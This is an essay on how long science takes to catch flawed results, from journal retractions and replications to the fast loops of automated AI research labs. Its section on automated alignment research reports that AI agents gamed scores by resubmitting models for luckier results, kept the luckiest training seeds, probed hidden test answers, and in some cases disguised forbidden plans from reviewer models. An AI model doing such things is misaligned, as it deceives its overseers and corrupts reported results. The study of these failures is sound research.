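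Shivantha and colleagues measured the wait more systematically. Between November 2017 and April 2024, they wrote to editors and publishers about 891 papers, mostly on women's health, that they had found untrustworthy. They had checked each paper for warning signs such as implausible recruitment times or patient groups that looked too similar. By the end of April 2024, the journals had decided on 263 papers, retracting 152, attaching an expression of concern to 75, correcting six and clearing 30.

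The median time to a decision was 38 months from the first letter, and only 13% of the papers had a decision within a year. This median is an estimate that counts undecided papers as still waiting, which avoids the truncation problem. It is consistent with the raw counts, in which 96 of the 187 papers that the team first reported in 2021 still had no decision in April 2024. The median varied by publisher, from seven months at Karger (nine papers) to 42 months at Elsevier (204 papers). In 2023 a committee of the British parliament recommended that publishers respond within two months.

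If the complainants were right, the verification latency had already ended when they complained, and the 38 months were an additional delay. During that delay, other researchers could keep building on the flawed papers, because the people who knew about the flaws had no way to warn every reader. The journals' decisions suggest that the complainants were usually right, since 86% of the decisions were retractions or expressions of concern. But the journals may have decided the clearest cases first, so the rate among the remaining 628 papers could be lower.

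An early warning does not always lead to a quick retraction. In the microRNA study, journals published a correction or an expression of concern about 40 papers before retracting them. The median time from that notice to retraction was 8.9 months.

### From publication to failed replication

Most retractions are for fraud, plagiarism or gross error. A fluke result usually stays in print, and only a replication can show that it was a fluke. Replications come much longer after publication than retractions do.

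The *Reproducibility Project: Psychology* repeated 100 studies published in three journals in 2008 and reported its results seven years later, in 2015. According to *Confounds in “Failed” Replications*, slightly more than 60% of the originally significant results were not significant the second time. The article also disputes several of these failures, because the original researchers found problems in the replication data. Most of their responses are now posted alongside the replication records but have not changed any verdict, while the project's report was cited nearly 3,000 times in its first three years. People can rely on a replication, like any other result, before anyone has checked it.

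The large replication project in the social and behavioural sciences whose results came out in spring 2026 took longer still. It tested papers published between 2009 and 2018, so its results came eight to seventeen years after the papers. Part of that gap is the length of the project, which was seven years according to Hochstrasser (2026) in *Reproducibility isn’t everything*. Individual teams will have finished their replications well before the end. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reports similar success rates across economics, education, business, sociology and political science, so the problem is not limited to psychology.

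Even then, the check may not be complete. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies of the size used in the project and found that one original study and one replication often provide too little information to tell whether the replication succeeded. If a claim needs two or three replications, its verification latency extends beyond the first.

These projects chose which papers to test and when, so their delays of seven to seventeen years don't show how long a first replication normally takes. Some of the findings may have had an earlier, less noticed test, which would make the true delay shorter. But most findings never get a replication. Researchers have the most reason to test highly cited studies, yet *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found an eligible replication for only 24 of the 89 studies it identified.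 Since fewer than half had one, the median delay for the group can't be calculated yet.

Rerunning an analysis can be much quicker. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 67 teams had done this for 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025, so each article was checked within two years and nine months of publication. The teams found that 58.2% of articles were fully reproducible from the final dataset, but only 28.4% were from the raw data, because the steps that turn raw data into a clean dataset were hard to reconstruct. But rerunning an analysis on the same data can't show that a result was a fluke, and many of the results that failed in the replication projects may have been flukes.

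The delay before human researchers catch a flawed result therefore varies widely. It is about two years for a typical retraction, under three years for an organised programme of reruns, and seven years or more for the large replication projects. The replication projects, which have the longest delays, find the most ordinary kind of error.

### What people built in the meantime

A long delay does little damage if nobody uses the result. Citation counts can't establish how much a result was used, because many references have little influence on the work that cites them. Medicine allows a more direct test through the *meta-analysis*, which combines the numerical results of several studies into one estimate. Anyone can remove a study, repeat the calculation and see whether the estimate changes, which is very close to the definition of dependence.

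Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They started with 1,330 retracted randomised trials, which had stood for a median of 21.3 months before retraction and had 82,398 citations between them. But only 312 of the trials had supplied data to a meta-analysis, across 847 systematic reviews. So roughly one citation in a hundred came from a review that had used a trial's numbers in its calculations. Some of the other citations will also reflect real dependence, for instance where a laboratory designed its next experiment around a trial, but nobody can test that dependence by removing the trial's data and recalculating.

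Xu and colleagues then repeated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials:

| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance, or both | 20.6% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

When Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, about four in five meta-analyses kept both the direction and the significance of their results. The main reason is probably that the other studies diluted the retracted trial's effect, since it was typically one study in six. Smaller meta-analyses were more likely to change, and 205 consisted entirely of retracted trials. Most research gets less protection from averaging. For example, a group may design a battery pack around a single measurement.

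#### How many dependents came before the retraction?

Of the 847 reviews, 523 appeared before any of the trials they included had been retracted, so their authors could not have learned of a problem from the official record. The other 324 appeared after the first retraction, when a search of Retraction Watch might have warned them. Some authors may have finished their analysis before the notice came out, but for many of these reviews a faster retraction would not have helped, because nobody checked for retractions.

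Dividing the 523 early reviews by all 1,330 trials gives about 0.4 reviews per trial before retraction. This is a crude estimate of the *latency ratio* (the expected number of direct dependents before the check) for one type of dependent. The ratio for all types is higher, since this estimate leaves out later trials, laboratory work, reviews in other languages and decisions by individual doctors. The estimate may also count too many reviews as dependents, because most would have reached a similar answer without the trial.

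A ratio of 0.4 is above the level at which families of errors can grow without end if corrections travel one link at a time. But that result assumes that every dependent gains its own dependents at the same rate. Systematic reviews feed into clinical guidelines, and guidelines mostly feed into treatment, so the chain tends to end after two or three links. Retracted trials can harm patients, but VITALITY gives no evidence that they start ever-growing families of false papers.

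Several guidelines can still draw on a single affected review. In 68 reviews, removing the retracted trials reversed at least one result in a way that would change the conclusion. Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that drew on those reviews, an average of 2.3 per review. As with citations, a guideline can draw on a review without depending on its faulty part. For example, a 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery used a review in which removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of one comparison between two drugs, but the guideline did not use that comparison.

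Shivantha and colleagues describe guidelines on the fetal pillow, an inflatable device that surgeons use to lift a baby's head during a caesarean section. The guidelines relied on a meta-analysis dominated by one trial. The guideline writers revised their advice after the trial's retraction, five years after the first concerns about it.

Revisions of that kind seem to be rare. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. The French research centre CRESS, summarising its own work in *retracted studies impact*, describes 50 systematic reviews, published in 25 leading medical journals, that included retracted studies. Of these reviews, 74% were published before the retractions.

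#### After a failed replication

*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 papers whose findings had failed to replicate, and compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number that its earlier pattern predicted. The average fell 14%, from 24.1 to 20.8 a year, and the gap widened over time. Four earlier studies with smaller samples had given mixed results.

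The average paper in the sample was published in 2007 and its failed replication in 2017, so it was cited for about ten years before the check. It kept most of its usual citation rate afterwards. Some of the later citations are critical (earlier studies estimate 3% to 12%), so favourable citations probably fell by somewhat more than 14%. The replications may not have caused the fall, because doubts about a paper may spread in other ways at the same time.

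Clark and colleagues could not tell how many of the citing papers relied on the failed finding. A paper that only mentions the finding as related work is unaffected when it fails. A 14% fall in citations might be a good result if the lost citations were the ones that relied on the finding, but it would be a bad one if authors who depend on a finding are the least willing to give it up. Finding out which is true would require reading the citing papers.

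#### Wikipedia

In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction, and another 20.1% afterwards without mentioning the retraction in the text. These problematic citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before someone removed them or added a warning.

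That period starts at the retraction, or at the citation if it came later. It therefore measures only the delay after the flaw was caught, which has to be added to the years that the paper stood before it was retracted. A warning counts only if it appears in the main text. A program called RetractionBot often marks the reference list much sooner, and citations that it had marked were corrected faster. Papers with more academic citations took longer to correct, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

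Flawed papers that get used also seem to stand longer before retraction. The retracted papers in Shi and colleagues' analysis had stood for a mean of 2,414 days, more than twice the mean in Joëts and Mignon's sample. We would expect such a gap, because a paper that stands longer has more time to gain dependents. Suppose one flawed paper lasts a year and another lasts nine, and each gains one dependent a year. The average delay per paper is five years, but nine of the ten dependents rest on the paper that lasted nine years, so the average delay per dependent is 8.2 years.

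If papers gain dependents at a steady rate, the average retraction delay, counted once per dependent, is the mean delay plus the variance divided by the mean. With Joëts and Mignon's figures, this is 1,045 + 1,225²/1,045, or about 2,480 days. The close match with Wikipedia is partly luck, because papers do not attract readers at a steady rate and some of the Wikipedia citations came after the retraction. But the direction of the effect is reliable, so a researcher who has unknowingly built on a paper that will be retracted should expect to wait much longer for the retraction than the average delay suggests.

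### Eighteen years and thirteen days

In March 2006, *Nature* published a paper that linked memory loss in Alzheimer's disease to one form of the protein amyloid beta. Sixteen years later, in July 2022, an investigation in *Science* reported signs that someone had manipulated the paper's images. *Nature* published a retraction almost two years after that, in June 2024.

The suspicious images had been in the paper since 2006, so a careful reader with the right software could have questioned them years earlier. Either nobody looked or nobody who looked spoke up, and that caused much more of the delay than the difficulty of the check.

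The idea that amyloid drives Alzheimer's disease is older than the 2006 paper, and part of its support comes from genetic evidence that some inherited mutations affecting amyloid cause the disease at an early age. That evidence doesn't depend on the paper. Experiments on the particular form of amyloid that the paper described are much more likely to have depended on it.

In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study linking hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, to more deaths among patients with COVID-19. Its data supposedly came from hundreds of hospitals through a small company called Surgisphere. Within days, readers noticed that the study included more COVID-19 deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. Surgisphere would not give independent auditors the full data, and three of the four authors retracted the paper after 13 days. On the same day, *The New England Journal of Medicine*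 retracted another paper that used Surgisphere data, about five weeks after publishing it.

Millions of people cared about the answer in 2020, and readers could compare the claims with public death counts. Few flawed papers get that much attention. Researchers still cited the papers after they were retracted. Joëts and Mignon note that one of the Surgisphere papers had 1,872 citations by February 2025, nearly five years after its retraction. It was retracted within a few weeks of publication, so almost all of these citations must have come afterwards. Many may cite it as an example of a scandal and not rely on its findings.

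The most important decision based on the *Lancet* study came three days after it appeared, when the World Health Organization announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its international COVID-19 trial. The WHO lifted the pause on 3 June, after a safety committee had reviewed the trial's own data. The study was retracted the next day, less than two weeks after it was published.

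## How quickly do automated systems build on their own results?

Human researchers usually take years to expose and withdraw a flawed result. AI research systems can produce a new result within hours, and in some, each agent can build on what the others have just found. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes one such system in enough detail to work out how fast it builds on its own results and when each check happens.

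### Five agents and a shared leaderboard

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could train unwanted behaviours out of other models. They chose ten behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, they picked a small open model with plenty of room for improvement and assigned five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on it.

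Four other agents first searched the web and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Each of the five then repeated the same loop:

1. The agent reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web, and ranks a few ideas.
2. It writes up its favourite as a short paper without results. The system freezes the paper, so the agent can't adjust its reasoning to fit the outcome.
3. Two automated reviewers read the code. One looks for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying answers from a stronger model, and the other compares the code with the paper.
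4. The approved code trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and three tests of general ability.
6. The score and the code go onto a shared forum, where the other agents can read and extend them.

Each run had five agents working at once and lasted at most 48 hours, ending sooner if the scores stopped improving. A run typically produced about 150 scored methods, which over the full 48 hours is one new method every 19 minutes, or one per 1.6 agent-hours. A run that reached 150 methods and stopped early was faster. The busiest team proposed 221 methods, an average of at least one every 13 minutes.

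Training took about 30 of the 96 minutes that an agent spent on each method. Scoring could take about as long, because Chen and colleagues accepted only benchmarks that could be scored in roughly 30 minutes. When a full benchmark was too slow, they used a sample of it or a faster scorer. So the agents worked at this pace partly because the researchers chose problems that could be checked quickly. If each check had taken a week, an agent that waited for its score would have completed less than one method a week.

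Chen and colleagues expect something like this with harder problems. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment research would then move more slowly than research on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Which checks came before reuse

The code review and the scoring both came before a method reached the forum, so other agents could not build on it until the checks were complete. *Verification latency* was therefore zero for any flaw the checks could expose.

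Several other checks came later. After each run, an automated monitor checked the agents' full records for cheating. Chen and colleagues also compared the leading methods on a benchmark whose contents the agents never saw. They ran the best method through Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the unwanted behaviour and a judge model scores the conversation. Finally, they tried the method on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. A method with a flaw that only these later checks could expose might stay on the leaderboard for almost two days.

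The cheating monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, in ten it used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewers. Some cases fell into more than one category. Until the run ended, other agents could copy any of these methods that got past the reviewers. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

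The early checks were quick but could miss real losses. A method passed the tests of general ability unless its score dropped by more than sampling noise could explain, roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods passed, although every one lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

### How good the methods were

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. The winning methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success), with 82% for deception. The top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to the larger models, and the audited methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

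Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people by collecting 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the tests of general ability and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

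The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted a written proposal and never saw a score, so they could not revise it. In 6.4 hours, a team of five agents working at the average pace would have scored about 20 methods, and could have learned from each one. The comparison shows that agents with rapid feedback can beat experienced people who have none, but not how long those people would have needed with the same computers and scoring program.

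The agents' winning scores are also too high on average, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were all equally good and the scoring program's random error had a standard deviation of three points, the best score would be about eight points too high on average. Real methods differ in quality, which reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. The held-out scores of the top methods avoid this bias, since nobody used those scores to pick the methods.

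For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, scoring each from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the middle method achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement. The evidence is thin, because they audited only four methods per failure. They offer several explanations, including that models this small may not be able to become much safer. But the results suggest that agents can keep improving a quickly computed score long after a slower check has stopped showing much improvement.

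### How much the agents relied on one another

The *latency ratio* for these teams depends on their *building interval*, which is 19 minutes divided by f, the share of new methods that directly depend on a given earlier one. The 19 minutes are easy to calculate, but f is unknown and the evidence about it is indirect.

The forum existed so that agents could extend one another's code, and removing it seemed to lower their scores. In a test on sycophancy, agents closed 23.3% of the distance to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it. However, this comparison used only one run per condition, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than this gap. The agents also settled on similar methods, and 98% of those for sycophancy used the same basic training technique. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the published literature, which all five agents had read, so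 the similarity is not good evidence that they copied one another either.

The ratio depends on f. If one new method in twenty depends directly on a given earlier one, the building interval is 6.4 hours, and a method posted halfway through a 48-hour run would gain about four direct dependents before the later checks. If half of all new methods depend on the current leader, the interval is 38 minutes, and a leader posted at the same point would gain 37. The leaders' scores are also the most likely to be inflated by luck, so a leaderboard concentrates building on the results that most need a second check.

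Copying code does not always carry a flaw forward. If method A got a lucky score and another agent extends it into method B, the system trains and scores B from scratch, so B's score does not depend on A's luck. The agent may still have wasted an hour and a half on a poor starting point. But if A contains a trick that raises the benchmark score without changing how the model behaves elsewhere, B inherits both the trick and the undeserved score, and scoring B again won't reveal the problem. Only this second case counts as *dependence* in the argument about compounding errors.

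### Other automated systems

The earlier Anthropic experiment, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 used a weak model to train a stronger one, worked in a similar way. The agents shared findings on a forum and uploaded their code for others to use. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that they worked for about 800 agent-hours over five days and that each training run took less than two hours. It doesn't report how many methods they finished, so the cycle time is uncertain.

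Those agents could ask for a score as often as they liked. In the extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random starting points and kept the luckiest version. Unlike the lucky method A above, this model was then used to train the next generation of models. Agents also worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten per several hundred hours of work, which would have removed most of the feedback that made the agents fast.

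Chen and colleagues also ran two larger experiments, in which twelve agents worked for a week on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. In these experiments the behavioural audit was part of the loop, and the system scored each submission on 548 conversations covering ten kinds of unwanted behaviour. Each result took several times as many agent-hours as in the small runs, partly because the models were bigger. The teams still submitted one every 30 or 44 minutes, because there were more agents and each had eight GPUs.

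| System | Cycle time (agent-hours per result) | Time between results | Reuse | First check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, small models | 1.6 | 19 minutes | Shared forum and code | Code review before training, then scoring before posting |
| Chen and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 5.9 | 30 minutes | Same research loop | Same loop, with an audit as the score |
| Chen and colleagues, 72 billion parameters | 8.9 | 44 minutes | Same research loop | Same loop, with an audit as the score |
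| Wen and colleagues | Not reported (training runs under 2 hours) | Not reported | Shared forum and code | Score from a remote server, whenever an agent asks |

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours, or roughly one every 70 minutes. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

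More time did not always bring better results. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the system found its best method with 80 hours left in the week, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. Counting those submissions as research output would overstate the system's productivity.

These systems also have better checks than most. Ding and colleagues surveyed autonomous research systems and found nine that ran a closed loop, in which results feed back into the next round without human help. Seven only re-ran steps mechanically. The developers of the eighth said that it validated its results, but nobody outside had confirmed this. Only the ninth had an externally validated check inside its loop, and it predated agents based on language models.

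### Beside the human delays

Comparing the time journals take to retract a paper with the time a laboratory takes to try its next idea is nearly meaningless. The average retracted paper stands for 1,045 days, about 78,000 times the 19 minutes one automated laboratory takes to try its next idea. The ratio is also large for human laboratories. A chemist who runs three reactions a day gets more than 3,000 results in 1,045 days, but this does not mean that 3,000 reactions depend on each flawed paper.

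The checking delay and the building interval can be meaningfully compared only if they come from the same pipeline. In Chen and colleagues' small runs, the first score came before any reuse, and the slower tests came within about two days for the few methods anyone meant to keep. The ratio of delay to building interval could be much higher after publication, when the checks that human science currently relies on would be too slow even for a modest pace of reuse. If agents elsewhere adopted a flawed method and produced one direct dependent a week, the method would have 149 direct dependents by the time of an average retraction.

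Human readers would also struggle to keep up inside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues required the short papers because agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. At half an hour each, 150 papers would take 75 hours to read. A person who works eight hours a day has 16 hours during a two-day run, so reading the output of a team of five agents would take about five people working full time.

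But people don't have to read everything, and reading a solution can be much easier than inventing one. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them. They expect that to change if researchers keep rewarding agents only for high scores, because the agents may eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify.

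### Could the gap grow 30,000-fold?

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, July 2026) uses "verification gap" to mean the distance between how much science produces and how much of it anyone can check. Mo calculates that agents could widen this gap by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years, based on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Mo used that rate as the slow case and the four-month doubling time of 2024 and 2025 as the fast case. Over five years, the horizon would double between 8 and 9 times at the slow rate and 15 times at the fast rate.

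In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, although the models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. Mo's calculation assumes that exponential growth continues for another five years.

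Forecasts like this are very sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which is reassuring about the trend so far. But if a four-month doubling time becomes 10% longer, the five-year factor falls from about 33,000 to about 13,000, and if it becomes 10% shorter, the factor rises to about 104,000. The reanalysis also could not rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time.

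#### Task length is not output

A bigger problem is that the time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can finish, not how many results it produces. An agent that used to finish ten one-hour tasks and now finishes one ten-hour task has a horizon ten times as long but has produced fewer results. Task length is also the time a person would need, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model takes.

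Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the horizon can grow much more than the pace of research. METR estimated that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, according to Newsroom America. That is the total boost, whereas a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. The estimate is uncertain, partly because the evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the twofold figure and thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit later gains.

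Horizons may also be growing more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation. This slower growth is evidence against Mo's factor, which depends only on growth and would be unaffected by a constant ratio between the horizons.

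Output could still grow by Mo's factor or more. Ten small teams of agents proposed 1,601 training methods in runs of two days or less, and anyone with enough computing power could start a thousand such teams without any change in the time horizon. The number of results could therefore rise faster or more slowly than the length of tasks.

#### Checking will not stand still

Mo also assumes that the human capacity to check stays constant. That may be roughly true of human experts, but AI systems already do some of the checking. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude reviewed the code and looked for cheating, and a program calculated the scores. The table shows the factor by which the ratio of output to checking would change over five years if checking capacity grew too.

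| Growth of checking capacity | Output doubles every 7 months | Output doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 33,000 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 12 | 1,000 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 1 | 86 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 0.01 | 1 |

The result depends almost entirely on the difference between the two growth rates, and Mo's calculation supplies only one of them.

Some evidence suggests that checking will lag behind building. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Running existing tests can speed up along with the rest of research, but agents are not yet much help in inventing new ones, which new kinds of results often need.

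When output grows relative to checking, the latency ratio does not necessarily rise by the same amount. If a field produces a thousand times as many results, but these are spread across a thousand times as many earlier ones, each result gains direct dependents no faster than before. The risk of compounding errors is greater when new work concentrates on a few popular results, which may happen if every agent starts by reading the same leaderboard.

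## Which results can be checked as fast as they are produced?

A check takes at least as long as its slowest step, which might be a multiplication or a year of watching patients. The table gives rough minimum delays. Real delays are often much longer because nobody starts the check, as happened with the images in the 2006 Alzheimer's paper.

| Kind of result | Rough minimum delay | What sets the minimum |
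|---|---|---|
| Explicit mathematical example | Seconds | Arithmetic |
| Proof written in a formal language | Minutes to hours | Running the proof checker and reading the statement |
| Written argument | Minutes for an AI reader, days for an expert on a dense proof | Finding the errors and sorting out false alarms |
| Analysis with shared code and data | Hours | Setting up and running the code |
| Trained AI model | Hours to weeks | Training time |
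| Laboratory or field experiment | Days to years | Growth, wear or seasons |
| Clinical trial | Years | Recruitment and follow-up |

### Mathematical proofs

Results that a single calculation can settle are the quickest to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

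By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. To check it, a computer multiplies out the Jacobian determinant to confirm that it is constant, then confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place and so has no inverse. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

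Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no single calculation can settle them. A proof assistant such as Lean checks the argument instead. A small core program, the kernel, tests whether each step of the formally written proof follows from the definitions, the rules of logic or an earlier theorem. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, the author writes a = 2k and b = 2m, then offers k + m as the number whose double is a + b. The kernel confirms that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). If the author had offered k × m by mistake, the kernel would have rejected the step.

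Once Lean has accepted a proof, people don't have to read it, but they do have to read the statement and every definition it uses. For example, Lean will accept a proof that a − b is never negative if someone has declared a and b to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because it then treats 2 − 3 as 0. The proof is valid, but the statement is false for ordinary subtraction, where 2 − 3 is −1.

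Formal checking can now follow a major result within days. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof on 24 November 2026. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, and Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, covered the result that month. The disproof had passed a formal check in Lean by the end of the month, at most six days after its release.

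Human readers had to check the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. They had to follow an argument and not just a calculation. According to Jeannot, an internal OpenAI model produced a family of counterexamples using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reported in May, the same month as the disproof, that nine outside mathematicians had verified it, so the wait was less than a month. But the problem was famous, and few results attract nine expert readers.

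Lean can check an argument only after someone has translated it into Lean's language, and the time this takes counts towards the *verification latency*. Even then, much of a mathematics paper is ordinary prose. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open AI models, points out that a formal check will miss a paragraph that claims more than the theorem proves.

### Rerunning published analyses

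AI agents can already do most reruns when the original team has shared its code and data. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), the better of two agents solved 60% of the easiest tasks. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the hardest level, where it received the code, the data and a readme file but no other instructions.

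Nadgir and colleagues also had people reproduce results from 20 papers, with or without an agent. The agent cut the time by more than half. Every assisted session finished within the three-hour limit, but a fifth of the unassisted ones did not. Chen and colleagues' automated laboratory took 1.6 agent-hours for each new method, so rerunning a well-documented result can take about as long as producing a new one.

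Checking a result by rerunning the experiment on the same hardware takes at least as long as the original run. If a model took five days to train, retraining it takes another five. A laboratory could avoid a backlog by starting each rerun as soon as the original experiment finished, but this would double its computing bill.

Reruns get much harder when something is missing. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce the central results of 100 papers from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) tested claims from that field, and *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) withheld the original code for a set of social science papers. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) covered 12 research areas.

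| Published results | What the agents had | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning papers | Code, data and trained model | 41% of papers |
| Machine learning papers | Code and data | 27% of papers |
| Machine learning papers | Data only | 15% of papers |
| Materials science claims | Varied, from the paper alone to finished outputs | 53% of claims |
| Social science regressions | No original code | Just over 40% of the coefficients it produced, exact after rounding |
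| 93 tasks in 12 research areas | Specialist software for each field | 14% of tasks in full |

The machine learning figures probably understate what AI can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The agents rarely failed for lack of computing power, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote out the method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers. Wu and colleagues also found that validation was the agents' weakest stage.

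A failed rerun is weak evidence that a paper is wrong if agents often fail on sound papers. Suppose one paper in ten reports a number that its own code does not produce, and an agent never reproduces such a number. If the agent succeeds on 41% of the sound papers, a failure means only a 16% chance that the paper is wrong. If it succeeds on 95% of them, the chance is 69%.

Some attempts to reproduce a result fail because of the data rather than the agent. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from 20 cancer papers. Of the 420 claims it could not reproduce, 251 failed because of problems with the data and 48 because of the agent's mistakes.

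Better packaging makes results much easier to reproduce. *ReproBridge* (2026) used coding agents to turn procedures that had already worked into cleaned-up code, a ready-made software environment, scripts that launch each experiment and a written guide. With these, each of the four models tested reproduced more than 90% of results on average. Checking a result a second time then takes little work, but someone still has to do the first check without the packaging.

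### Finding errors by reading

A rerun won't reveal that an experiment lacked a control group or that a proof uses a lemma where it doesn't apply. Someone has to find such errors by reading, and in May 2025 AI models were bad at it. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from 83 papers containing 91 errors. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every error, and each was serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors. Only 6.1% of its reports matched a known error, so a reader would have gone through about 16 reports to find one.

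In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass. Google's tool, which splits a paper into segments and uses more computing time on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

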